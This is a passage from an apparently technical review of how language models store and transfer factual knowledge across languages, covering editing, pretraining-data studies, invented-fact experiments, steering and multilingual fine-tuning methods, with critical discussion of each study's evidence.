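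Hase and colleagues tested English facts, so their result doesn't show how misleading edits are across languages. It does mean researchers should not treat an editing rate, such as the 8.4% for BLOOM, as the share of facts a model stores jointly across languages. Hase and colleagues also criticise editing a location to confirm that a fact is stored there, because an edit elsewhere might have worked just as well. The same objection applies in part to the "language-independent" neurons in BERT and mGPT.

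### Which facts look shared

The strongest evidence that two languages share a stored fact comes from facts whose subject and answer have similar spellings in both. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, editing such a fact in one language often changes it in the other, as we would expect if the languages use the same parameters. But similar spelling also makes this test easier to pass, so the result does not establish that the model learned the fact only once.

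Facts seem to be stored more separately when languages use different scripts, especially facts about Chinese culture in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Complete separation is unlikely as a general rule, however, because disabling a few experts in GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3 removed correct answers across many languages and scripts. A partly shared store that each language accesses with different keys would fit both results. It would also explain why activating the right experts doesn't help when the rest of the hidden state is wrong.

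The evidence that a fact is stored once is weakest for well-known facts that a model gets right in every language, such as the capital of France. These facts probably have several copies or routes, and the number may depend on how often the fact appears in the training text. Bandarkar and colleagues couldn't apply their method to such facts. They also used the same languages to find the experts and to test them. A stricter experiment would be to identify a question's experts using only European languages, switch them off, and ask the question in Chinese, Hindi and Hebrew.

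## Training studies: how a fact learned in one language reaches another

Editing changes a finished model, so it can't show where the model learned a fact. A model that correctly answers "Ottawa" in Korean may have learned the fact from Korean text (direct exposure), or it may have learned it only from English text and still be able to use it in Korean (transfer). To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what the training text contained. Most developers don't publish theirs, so ECLeKTic relied on Wikipedia. Training studies instead count facts in a published corpus, delete facts from it, or add invented facts that the model can't have learned anywhere else.

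### Counting facts in OLMo's training text

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, whose developers published its mostly English training corpus and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The researchers tested checkpoints up to step 400,000 (about 1.7 trillion tokens) on 1,197 facts from KLAR in 12 languages. They estimated how often a fact appears in a language by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its answer as spelled in that language.

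English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and then hardly improved. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off much lower, before step 2,000, while French, Spanish and Catalan kept improving. A language's script mattered more than whether it was related to English. Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, kept improving, while Greek, which is distantly related but has its own alphabet, levelled off early. In each language, consistency with English rose and fell with accuracy, because the model could almost always recall a fact in English if it could recall it in that language.

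At the last checkpoint, the probability that the model recalled a fact had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. But this probability is an average over facts of similar frequency, and such averages can follow frequency closely even if frequency predicts the recall of individual facts poorly. The high correlation therefore does not rule out a substantial role for transfer between languages.

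A second analysis in the same study shows that frequency is a poor guide to whether a fact is recalled. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest. The table uses their counts for facts whose names are not spelled the same in any of the other languages. Its last column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, regardless of frequency.

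| Language | Facts recalled | Threshold (documents) | Recalled facts below the threshold | Accuracy of the threshold | Accuracy of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.7% | 108 | 7 of 747 | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| French | 60.4% | 19 | 134 of 570 | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Spanish | 53.3% | 5 | 106 of 497 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Turkish | 37.5% | 3,068 | 369 of 396 | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 31.0% | 201 | 319 of 336 | 70.2% | 69.0% |
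| Chinese | 26.3% | 502 | 296 of 313 | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| Arabic | 17.5% | 3,485 | 209 of 210 | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The threshold does not beat the constant guess by much more than five percentage points in any language. We can safely predict that the model will recall very frequent facts (in Russian, it recalled nearly all facts that occur in more than 1,000 documents), but such facts are scarce in languages not written in the Latin alphabet.

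Liu and colleagues attribute the recalled facts below the threshold mainly to transfer from English. Some probably were transferred, since many facts in these languages appear in very few documents or none. But the thresholds are too high to identify rare facts reliably. In Arabic, a fact could appear in 3,000 documents and still count as rare, so the category contains almost everything the model recalled in Arabic, including whatever it learned from Arabic text.

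The types of fact also make guessing possible. Most of the recalled facts below the threshold belong to relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. They also include musical instruments and manufacturers in languages with non-Latin scripts, and more relations, such as citizenship, in Latin-script languages. A model can often guess a country's continent but not a person's birthplace, and the model tested almost never got birthplaces right in Arabic.

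The hidden states give better evidence for transfer. After about step 50,000, prompts for the recalled facts below the threshold were more similar to their English versions than prompts for equally infrequent facts that the model got wrong. Ukrainian showed little difference, perhaps because it benefits more from Russian than from English. However, prompts for the facts the model got wrong also became more similar to their English versions during training, and it still did not learn to recall those facts.

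### Deleting facts from Persian text

Deleting a fact from the training text gives a clearer answer than counting how often it appears there. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* starts with a model of 572 million parameters, trained on 187 billion tokens of English and code. The researchers then trained it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, from which they had removed information about the subjects of 500 facts. To test each fact, they compared the model's probabilities for the right answer and four deliberately similar wrong ones, such as other Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian.

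| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in Persian on facts it got right in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Without sentences that contain both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Without any sentence that contains the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| Sentences about the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.6% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% |

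The baseline for the 39.9% transfer score reported earlier is therefore 27.5%, the score of a model trained on no Persian. Training on Persian text that doesn't mention the subjects adds about 12 percentage points, and training on Persian text about them adds another 20. Even complete transfer would not produce a score of 100%, because some of the correct answers in English are also guesses.

Deleting every mention is also a harsh test of transfer. It removes the subject's name, so the model has to connect a Persian spelling it has never seen with the person described in English text. A real model would usually have seen the name in Persian, but not the fact. Deleting only the sentences that contain both subject and answer keeps the name, but the model can still infer the fact from neighbouring sentences. A realistic transfer score for these facts may lie between the two results, 39.9% and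 48.9%. Adding the names back in neutral sentences lowered accuracy, perhaps because those sentences were repetitive.

Transfer depended on how often the English text mentioned the subject. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, the score was close to that of the English-only model. It reached 51% for subjects with 1 to 10 million mentions, compared with 82% after training on the complete Persian text. Facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world scored only 25.0%, but the model knew so few of them in English that this is about 6 facts out of 24. When the wrong answers were random instead of close, their score rose to 55.2%. A Persian name is then enough to pick out the Iranian city. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* found that this kind of guess accounted for much of the apparent transfer in multilingual BERT.

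### Teaching invented facts

Invented facts make it possible to control every exposure. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, wrote 2,048 of them, for example about a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in two languages and mixed in documents about each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language, in all 16 combinations. Multiple-choice questions then measured recall. For languages A and B, they fitted

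accuracy in A = c + β(A) × N(A) + β(B) × N(B)

where N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of exposures in each language. The ratio β(B)/β(A) is the value of reading a fact once in B, relative to reading it once in A, for answering a question in A. They averaged it over both directions.

| Languages and model size | Ordinary text | Text with shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic, 360 million parameters | 0.9% | 12.6% |
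| English and Arabic, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian, 360 million parameters | 1.9% | 23.3% |

At 0.9%, a thousand exposures in the other language have about the same effect as nine in the language of the question. These values are far lower than the Persian result, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a transfer score counts right answers, including lucky ones, while this ratio compares the effects of exposures. The ratio is also approximate, because its formula is linear while accuracy rises steeply with the first exposures and then flattens.

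Gaber and colleagues looked for the cause with cloned languages, a design also used in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024). They duplicated the vocabulary so that the same English text could appear in two non-overlapping sets of tokens. Grammar, word order and culture were identical, yet the value of an exposure in the other copy was about zero (−2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one). It stayed there even when both copies contained the same documents apart from the invented facts. Different tokens are therefore enough to stop a fact learned in one copy from reaching the other, at least in models of this size trained on this much text.

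When the researchers made each pair of matching tokens share half of their initial vector, the value rose to 82.7%. Sharing a fifth gave only 8.6%. When matching tokens started with identical vectors but training could change them, the value was 78.6%, so training made the two copies somewhat different.

The last column of the table shows results from testing this idea on real languages. The researchers replaced each Arabic or Russian word with an English dictionary equivalent but kept the original word order and grammar. The result depends on the shared tokens having the same meaning. With a shuffled dictionary, the value for Arabic fell to 3.0%, and spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3%.

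Most of the barrier remains even after this change, possibly because of the names. The method spells words that aren't in the dictionary letter by letter, probably including invented company names, so the subject of a fact may still have had different tokens in the two languages. This is plausible because in Piratla and colleagues' work on ECLeKTic, keeping the original names closed most of the gap for some models.

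The direction of transfer is hard to reconcile with a lexical English pivot. With shared tokens, an exposure in Arabic counted 17.9% as much as one in English for English questions, but an exposure in English counted only 7.3% as much as one in Arabic for Arabic questions. If the model answered Arabic questions through English, facts learned from English text should have transferred better than facts learned from Arabic text. Gaber and colleagues attribute the difference to vocabulary, since much of the English vocabulary never appears in the converted Arabic. These models were also trained on as much Arabic as English, so they were less likely than Llama-2 to develop an English pivot.

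### Shared names and parallel text

Shared names alone do not guarantee transfer. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 2 million parameters on two artificial languages. Every sentence stated where or when a person was born or died. The languages shared tokens for people, cities and years, but their other words differed. The models recalled over 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, while recall in the other language ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the training data.

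One influence was the share of parallel facts, meaning facts that the training text states in both languages. A model with 30% parallel facts recalled all the remaining facts across languages, whereas one with 8% did not. To see what differed inside the models, the researchers compared hidden states just before the answer. For the states X of a fact in one language and Y in the other, they calculated

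unification = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

where sim is the average cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that the states are as similar across languages as within one. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with recall across languages. In models that transferred badly, states went through an early phase in which they grouped by language rather than by meaning.

Blum and colleagues argue that this happens when the language is easy to recognise and helps to predict the answer. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so a model can improve its guesses by learning to recognise the language of a sentence before it learns any facts about people. They tested this by adding the same number of new facts in two ways. Transfer improved when the additions made each city and year equally common in both languages, even without any parallel facts, and was worst when they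 increased the imbalance.

This is consistent with the results for cloned languages, where having the same documents in both copies produced no transfer. In those experiments, the names also had different tokens in each copy. Parallel text may help mainly when the languages already share something, such as a name, that lets a model connect the two versions of a sentence.

Mixed-language text has given less consistent results. Gaber and colleagues replaced random words with their translations during training, which raised the value of an exposure only from 0.9% to 2.2%. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that adding such text improved cross-lingual transfer more than adding 20 times as much monolingual text, though this result is for general abilities rather than particular facts. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents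 for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), leaving out bilingual documents lowered exact matches on XQuAD from 30.4% to 27.5%, but XQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer, so the model doesn't have to recall it.

Models can also learn new facts through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on English documents about Harry Potter and on question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, then tested them on both in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. Accuracy in English rose, but the gap between English and the other languages remained. The researchers scored answers about the invented authors by word overlap with the correct English answer, because the models often replied in English. A correct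 answer in French would therefore score badly, so the multiple-choice Harry Potter quiz is better evidence.

Chua and colleagues then translated parts of the training text into randomly chosen languages, so that each passage appeared in only one language. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles mixed in this way improved the Harry Potter results in several languages, including English. The articles didn't mention Harry Potter, so the models can't have learned the answers from them. The models must have become better at using what they already knew, or at answering this kind of question.

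### When EuroLLM develops shared concepts

If facts transfer badly between languages because a model develops shared concepts too late in training, tests at successive checkpoints should show the delay. Körner and colleagues repeated their noun-translation experiment at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens.

Averaging a concept's states over several languages already worked well at early checkpoints, and the researchers found no long period in which the model had only separate concepts for each language. But the checkpoints average about 150 billion tokens apart, and OLMo reached most of its accuracy in English within 209 billion tokens. A short early phase of separate concepts, like the one in Blum and colleagues' small models, could easily fall between two checkpoints.

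The space was more useful for some languages than others. Averaging helped most when the model had to write English, less for Chinese and least for Russian, the same order as their shares of the training text. The model could hardly translate words from or into Swahili and Welsh, which are not in the training mix, but it could translate Cantonese, probably because Cantonese is similar to Mandarin.

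EuroLLM's ordinary translation improved in the last tenth of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. In that phase, its parallel text also began to include pairs of languages without English. Körner and colleagues suggest that this change brought the languages closer together, but the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so the cause is uncertain.

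Their error analysis also limits what we can conclude from the accuracy figures. As with "avocat" earlier, averaging changed the translation of the Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow", and both are correct. Wrong answers were more often related to the right word, such as "drink" for "liquor", than unrelated to it. The averaged states therefore carried part of the meaning even when the model couldn't produce the exact word.

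### Why shared concepts don't guarantee shared facts

EuroLLM's nouns and Gaber and colleagues' invented companies are at opposite extremes of how often a model encounters them in training. The model has read common nouns many times in each language, often in translated sentence pairs. It has seen a rare name in few contexts, perhaps in only one language. Körner and colleagues found a similar difference among nouns. For the rarest French and Spanish words, translation into English was worse from averaged states than from the word itself, so the shared space seems least reliable for words that, like rare names, the model has seldom seen.

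A simplified calculation shows why similar hidden states may still not be enough. Suppose a model reads a fact in English, and the subject's name activates the neurons of an MLP in the pattern k. One training step changes the MLP's second weight matrix W by

ΔW = −η g kᵀ

where g is the direction in which a change in the MLP's output would increase the error, and η is the learning rate. When the model later reads the Arabic name, with the pattern k′, the change adds

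ΔW k′ = −η g (k · k′)

If the two patterns have little in common, training on the English sentence has almost no effect on the Arabic question at this layer. The same problem limits ROME edits. A real training step also changes other layers, so the formula doesn't rule out transfer by other routes. But for the fact to transfer through this layer, the names have to activate similar neurons when the model learns it. If their hidden states become similar only in later layers, or later in training, that may be too late.

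Similar structure can also develop without any connection between the languages. In the cloned languages, Gaber and colleagues found that the two sets of token vectors were arranged in nearly the same way, and a linear transformation could largely map one set onto the other. But matching tokens had unrelated vectors, and facts did not transfer between the languages.

*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) examines facts that bilingual models had already learned in both languages, with answers spelled differently in each. Switching off the neurons identified for a fact in one language reduced recall of that fact in the other language more than switching off another fact's neurons did. Switching off the neurons identified in the language being tested generally reduced recall much more. The models thus relied partly on the same components to recall a fact in both languages, as in Bandarkar and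 colleagues' experiments with experts, but this sharing may have developed after the models had read the fact in both languages.

Direct exposure therefore matters more than transfer for most facts in languages far from English, while transfer contributes most for prominent subjects and languages with similar spellings. This favours the earlier suggestion that Llama-2 picked up its answer about Canada, "Toronto", from Chinese text, and that its English knowledge was too weakly connected to the Chinese name to correct the mistake. Counting how often each city appears with Canada in the Chinese training text would be a simple test, but Meta has not published that text.

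## Steering, prompting and further training: what improves consistency

Changing a model's prompt or hidden states should not produce the answer in Korean if the model never learned the fact in a form it can use in Korean. The linear shortcut and the translation and recall vectors described earlier recovered some answers without supplying any facts, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Other interventions help show how much of the inconsistency comes from failing to retrieve facts the model has learned. A higher consistency score alone doesn't show that retrieval improved, because a model can also become more consistent by learning new facts or by giving the same wrong answer in every language.

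### Does closeness to English predict right answers?

Many proposed remedies make hidden states more like those of English prompts, which is useful only if closeness to English helps a model answer correctly. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with multiple-choice questions about short passages, story endings and common sense. The questions test understanding more than factual recall, since the passages contain the answers.

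Their measure, DALI (Discriminative Alignment Index), gives each question a yes or no at every layer. Suppose a story has two possible endings. E₁ and E₂ are the hidden states at the last token of the English story with each ending, and F₁ and F₂ are the states for the French translations. The question counts as aligned if

sim(E_i, F_i) > sim(E_i, F_j) for all i ≠ j

where sim is the cosine similarity. Comparing similarities is safer than using their raw values, because even unrelated texts often have similar hidden states. But with only two endings, a question can easily pass by chance. A stricter version also requires translations to be more similar than different endings in the same language. At layer 14, 92.9% of the Hindi stories passed the first test and 64.9% passed the stricter one.

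The researchers used three alignment measures to compare questions that Llama answered correctly in both languages with questions it answered correctly only in English. Those it answered correctly in both were more often aligned in 30 of 33 comparisons across languages and tests, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8. The comparisons reuse the same questions, so they aren't independent. Difficulty could explain part of the pattern, since a simple passage may produce both similar hidden states and correct answers.

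To test for a cause, Ravisankar and colleagues patched hidden states from English runs into runs that had failed in another language. Llama had answered 148 reading questions correctly in English but not in Italian. Patching the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of them. Some patches may have carried over only the letter of the right option, so the researchers also patched in states from unrelated English questions whose answer had the same letter. For 41.2% of the failures, only the state from the matching question worked.

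The Italian runs therefore lacked something in their middle layers that the English runs had. Distance from English may not have been the problem, because the English state came from a run that had already processed the passage successfully, and a state from a successful Spanish run might have worked just as well. In these tests, the model answers with the same Latin letters in every language, so the failures can't come from converting an answer into Italian. The patch also brings in the result of the English run, so it doesn't show that the Italian run already contained the answer.

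### Moving all states in the same way

Patching needs an English version of every question. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) instead applies one transformation to all hidden states of a language when a model judges whether claims are true. The method, RoSh, shifts the states and rotates them to match English. A small invented example shows why the rotation matters. Suppose that later layers use only the first coordinate and treat a positive value as "true":

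| Claim | English state | Arabic state | Arabic after the shift | Arabic after shift and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| True | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| False | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

The second coordinate of the Arabic states separates true claims from false ones, but the later layers don't use it. The shift gives both languages the same average, but afterwards one true claim and one false claim have a positive first coordinate. A 90-degree rotation then corrects all four claims. In real models, *Fair Fact-Checking* attributes 43% of the improvement to the shift and 74% to the rotation; the total exceeds 100% because the two effects overlap.

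Like the translation and recall vectors, the transformation is the same for every input. If it improved results on new claims, that would mean the Arabic states already contained the necessary information in a form that later layers didn't use. Such an improvement would be better evidence of existing knowledge than one from an English patch, although recognising a true claim is easier than recalling an answer.

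### Steering English towards other languages

Manev worked in the opposite direction and tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. For subjects with different answers in the two languages, the method pairs an answer the model preferred in the target language, c⁺, with one it preferred in English, c⁻. An English multiple-choice prompt p offers both in random order. The steering vector for layer L is

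v(L) = average of [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)] over all pairs

where a is the hidden state at the answer token. Manev tried all 48 layers and 15 strengths, then tested the best settings on other subjects.

One alternative was a persona prompt, which told the model to take the perspective of a typical person who had grown up in Germany, Spain or Bulgaria and still lived there. Another was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the English answers and those in the target language, using every pair of different candidate answers:

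| Target language | Original model | Persona prompt | Steering vector | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

The improvements were statistically significant for Bulgarian and German but not for Spanish. When Manev also included pairs of identical answers, both the vector and the persona prompt increased the distance for Spanish.

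The vectors also affected questions that needed no correction. In the worst settings, the Bulgarian vector worsened the results for 182 ordinary subjects and improved them for 36, while the Spanish vector worsened 234 and improved 58. The persona prompt and DPO changed these answers very little. Manev compared distributions of answers rather than counting correct ones, so we can't tell from the results how much the vectors reduced accuracy.

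Another test covered everyday customs, such as what to do with empty plastic bottles, which people in Germany return to a machine for a deposit. Without intervention, the model chose the option typical of the target country in 32.7% of cases. The persona prompt raised this to 86.0%, but steering reached only 33.3% and DPO stayed at 32.7%. The steering vector seems to capture preferences between particular answers rather than a more general German, Spanish or Bulgarian perspective.

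The persona prompt contains no answers, so the model must already have been able to give the preferred ones in English. Manev reasonably concludes that part of the inconsistency comes from selecting among known answers. This conclusion applies best to questions with several right answers, such as the citizenship of Boris Spassky, who held both Russian and French citizenship. For questions with one right answer, matching another language may introduce errors. If Gemma gave "Toronto" as Canada's capital in Bulgarian, a successful intervention would make it give "Toronto" in English too.

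### Searching for a fact in several languages

A model may also recall a fact better if it reasons in a language other than that of the question. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The instructions were always in the language of the question. One prompt told the model to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Another let the model choose a language after considering where the fact came from.

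They used the ECLeKTic questions, which concern facts documented in one language, and 2,000 subjects from CLIKE, a set of more widely documented facts in 13 languages. The table shows accuracy on CLIKE for some of these languages:

| Language of the question | Direct answer | Reasoning in the same language | Through English | Through a language the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 72.6% | 66.5% | 75.5% |
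| French | 64.4% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 74.9% |
| Russian | 50.2% | 58.1% | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| Hebrew | 49.4% | 62.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 52.6% | 67.2% | 66.8% |
| All questions | 54.6% | 62.1% | 66.2% | 70.4% |

None of these prompts supplies the missing fact, so the gains suggest that the models already held many of the answers. Extra reasoning explains only some of the improvement. On ECLeKTic, reasoning in the same language added about 6 percentage points, going through English added 9, and letting the model choose the language added 15.

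Diskind and colleagues conclude that models know things that can't be accessed through English. That is probably right, but their comparison may understate how well English works. Routing English questions through English did no better than answering directly, whereas reasoning in English raised accuracy to 72.6%, so the English route seems to have involved less reasoning than the others. For English questions, choosing a language was only 3 points better than reasoning in English.

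Telling the model to use the language of the original Wikipedia article didn't help either. Accuracy on ECLeKTic was 51.0% with this instruction and 53.1% when the model chose the language itself, possibly because thinking about a fact's origin provides useful cues. Making the model switch languages within one response brought no improvement, because in 99% of cases it kept the answer it had given after the first switch.

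Separate attempts were more useful. When the model made 13 attempts in the language of the question, at least one was right for 76.1% of the CLIKE questions. With one attempt in each of 13 languages, this rose to 86.3% overall, and from 68.5% to 86.2% for Japanese questions. These figures overstate what the model can reliably recall, since more varied attempts also produce more lucky guesses. A majority vote over the 13 languages was right for only 72.3% of questions. The best method, a vote over 13 attempts in which the model chose the language each time, reached 75.0%.

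### More consistent, but not always more correct

Higher accuracy automatically makes answers more consistent. To see whether their methods did anything beyond this, Diskind and colleagues sorted pairs of answers into three states s: both right, one right and both wrong. They then calculated how consistent the answers would be if only accuracy had changed:

expected consistency = Σ P_old(agree | s) × P_new(s), summed over the three states

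The 13-language vote was about 6 percentage points more consistent than this calculation predicts, and the simpler method of letting the model choose a language was 4.3 points more consistent. Both differences were highly significant. Diskind and colleagues consider the extra consistency a benefit in its own right.

Most of the consistency gain beyond what higher accuracy explains probably comes from agreement on wrong answers. Two right answers almost always agree, and a right answer almost never agrees with a wrong one, so neither group leaves much room for improvement. Suppose that in the original model, 40% of pairs are both right, 30% have one right answer and 30% are both wrong, and that a third of the both-wrong pairs agree. Consistency is then 40 + 0 + 10 = 50%. If the new method changes the groups to 60%, 20% and 20%, and a third of the both-wrong pairs still agree, consistency would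 be 60 + 0 + 6.7 = 66.7%. For consistency to be 6 points higher than that, about 63% of the both-wrong pairs would have to agree.

Facts with several right answers could account for some of the extra consistency. A vote over answers in the same 13 languages also tends to give the same result whatever language the question is in. If the answer in most of those languages is "Toronto", the model will answer "Toronto" consistently.

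### Rewards pooled over twelve languages

Prompting in several languages takes more compute for every question. *PolyFact* examines whether training can build the improvement into the model instead. Its dataset has 58,807 facts from Wikidata, each written as a multiple-choice question in 12 languages. The study used it to train OLMo-2-7B, a mostly English model, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which is more multilingual.

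Their method is a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which generates several attempts at a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. An attempt consists of 12 answers, one per language, and its reward is

R = Σ r(language) + B

A right answer scores r = 1, a wrong option 0, and an answer that matches none of the options −0.5. The bonus B is 1 if all 12 answers are right and 0 otherwise. The model attempts each fact eight times. According to *PolyFact*, pooling the languages concentrates learning on facts that the model answers inconsistently. But if training compares only the total rewards of the eight attempts, a fact that is always right in English and always wrong in Japanese produces eight equal rewards, so there is no learning signal. To learn from such a fact, the model would have to get the Japanese answer right at least occasionally.

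The study compares this with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the right answer in each language separately. DCO makes the model's probabilities more similar across translated prompts, and CM-Align uses the model's English behaviour as the reference for other languages. The table shows percentages for the original models and changes in percentage points in the other rows. The *PolyFact* column covers nine languages with plenty of training text.

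| Model and method | *PolyFact* accuracy | KLAR accuracy, trained languages | KLAR accuracy, other languages | Right in all 12 languages | Consistently wrong in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-2-7B, original** | 46.7 | 24.6 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 | +1.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 | +4.7 | +2.6 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +11.8 | +8.9 | +2.6 | +0.1 |
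| GRPO with pooled rewards | +2.7 | +8.4 | +5.9 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B, original** | 54.2 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 | +2.8 | +4.1 | +3.4 | −0.2 |
| DCO | +5.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +6.5 | +1.3 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +5.6 | +3.2 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| GRPO with pooled rewards | +5.2 | +9.4 | +8.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved multiple-choice accuracy most, but in OLMo hardly any of the gain carried over to KLAR, where the model has to write the answer itself. DCO produced the most consistent answers in both models, but in OLMo more than a third of the additional agreement was on wrong answers. On KLAR, GRPO with pooled rewards did best in Qwen, while CM-Align did best in OLMo, perhaps because English is a better guide for a model trained mostly on English.

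The KLAR gains probably came from the models getting better at using facts they already knew, or at answering this type of question, rather than from learning new facts. The evaluation left out facts that overlapped with the training set, and the models also improved in languages that weren't used in training.

But much of the improvement isn't specific to cross-lingual recall. *PolyFact* describes GRPO as narrowing the gap between OLMo's strong and weak languages, since accuracy rose by a relative 162% in Arabic and only 17% in English. In absolute terms, the gap between English and Chinese grew from 53 to about 58 percentage points, as English rose from 62.9% to about 74% and Chinese from 9.8% to 15.2%.

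### Continued pretraining and language-specific neurons

Before some of these runs, the researchers trained both models further on 235.5 million tokens of translated text, mostly talks in several languages. They expected this to bring the languages' hidden states closer together. The extra training slightly improved OLMo's consistency on the multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on KLAR fell by 7.5 points in the trained languages and 5.0 in the others. Qwen's KLAR accuracy fell by 8.8 and 12.0 points, respectively. GRPO also worked less well when it started from these models than from the originals. KLAR accuracy in the trained languages was 3.1 points lower for OLMo and 11.1 points lower for Qwen.

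*PolyFact* attributes the drop to a disruption in how the models write answers, not to lost knowledge. This is plausible for OLMo, whose multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. It is less convincing for Qwen, which also lost 5.2 points on multiple-choice questions in languages with plenty of training text. Either way, parallel text can make a model more consistent on one test but worse at recalling facts on another.

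The study also looked for changes inside OLMo. In one Spanish and one Chinese example, the logit lens showed the right answer in English in the original model's late layers, but the model failed to write it in the prompt language (for instance, it had "London" but not "Londres"). After GRPO, the word in the prompt language overtook the English one. Training seems to have improved the conversion from English to the prompt language, although two examples can't show how common this is.

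To find neurons that specialise in a language, the researchers measured how often each neuron was active on the same text in each of the 12 languages. They scaled these frequencies to sum to 1 and calculated their entropy, which is highest for a neuron equally active in all languages and zero for one active in a single language. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned each to the language that activated it most often. After GRPO, the number assigned to English rose from 1,671 to 2,310, while the number for Bengali fell from 424 to 271 and for Swahili from 337 to 232. Supervised fine-tuning changed these numbers very little.

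*PolyFact* interprets this as less specialisation by language and more sharing, but the measure can't show that. It always selects the most specialised 1% of neurons, so the counts show only how those neurons are distributed. The model may rely more on English, or the neurons for other languages may have become less specialised. Switching off the English neurons and asking questions in Swahili would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study didn't do this.

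### When English has the wrong answer

If English is the reference, a model may lose facts it can recall only in another language. Ravisankar and colleagues name this as a risk of their own approach. For example, a model might correctly answer in German that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, but give the wrong name in English. Moving the German answer closer to the English one would make the model more consistent but less accurate.

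Training a model to match the combined answers of all languages, rather than its English answers, can still reinforce errors. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) proposes two rewards, one for matching the English answers and one for matching the combined answers of all languages. The method is for reasoning tasks and needs no answer key. If it were applied to a fact that a model knows in only one of 12 languages, both rewards would usually favour the wrong answer. Diskind and colleagues tried to preserve correct answers that appear in few languages by also considering minority responses. On ECLeKTic, this gained 16.0 points, compared with 15.3 for a majority vote.

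A narrower form of alignment may reduce the damage. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) aligns only the part of a model's output that indicates whether a claim is true and lets everything else vary between languages. It still uses the English judgement as the reference, so it could carry an English error into other languages. The rewards in *PolyFact* avoid this by checking answers against Wikidata. But they protect local knowledge only where Wikidata has the right answer, and Wikidata is most likely to lack facts documented in a single language.

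There is little direct evidence of how much knowledge alignment erases. CM-Align lowered Qwen's accuracy on Global-MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 2.0 points in languages with plenty of training text and by 3.2 in the others. But supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use English as a reference, caused similar losses of 1.3 and 2.9 points. A better test would take facts that a model gets right in German, Hindi or Japanese but wrong in English, and count how many it still gets right in those languages after alignment.
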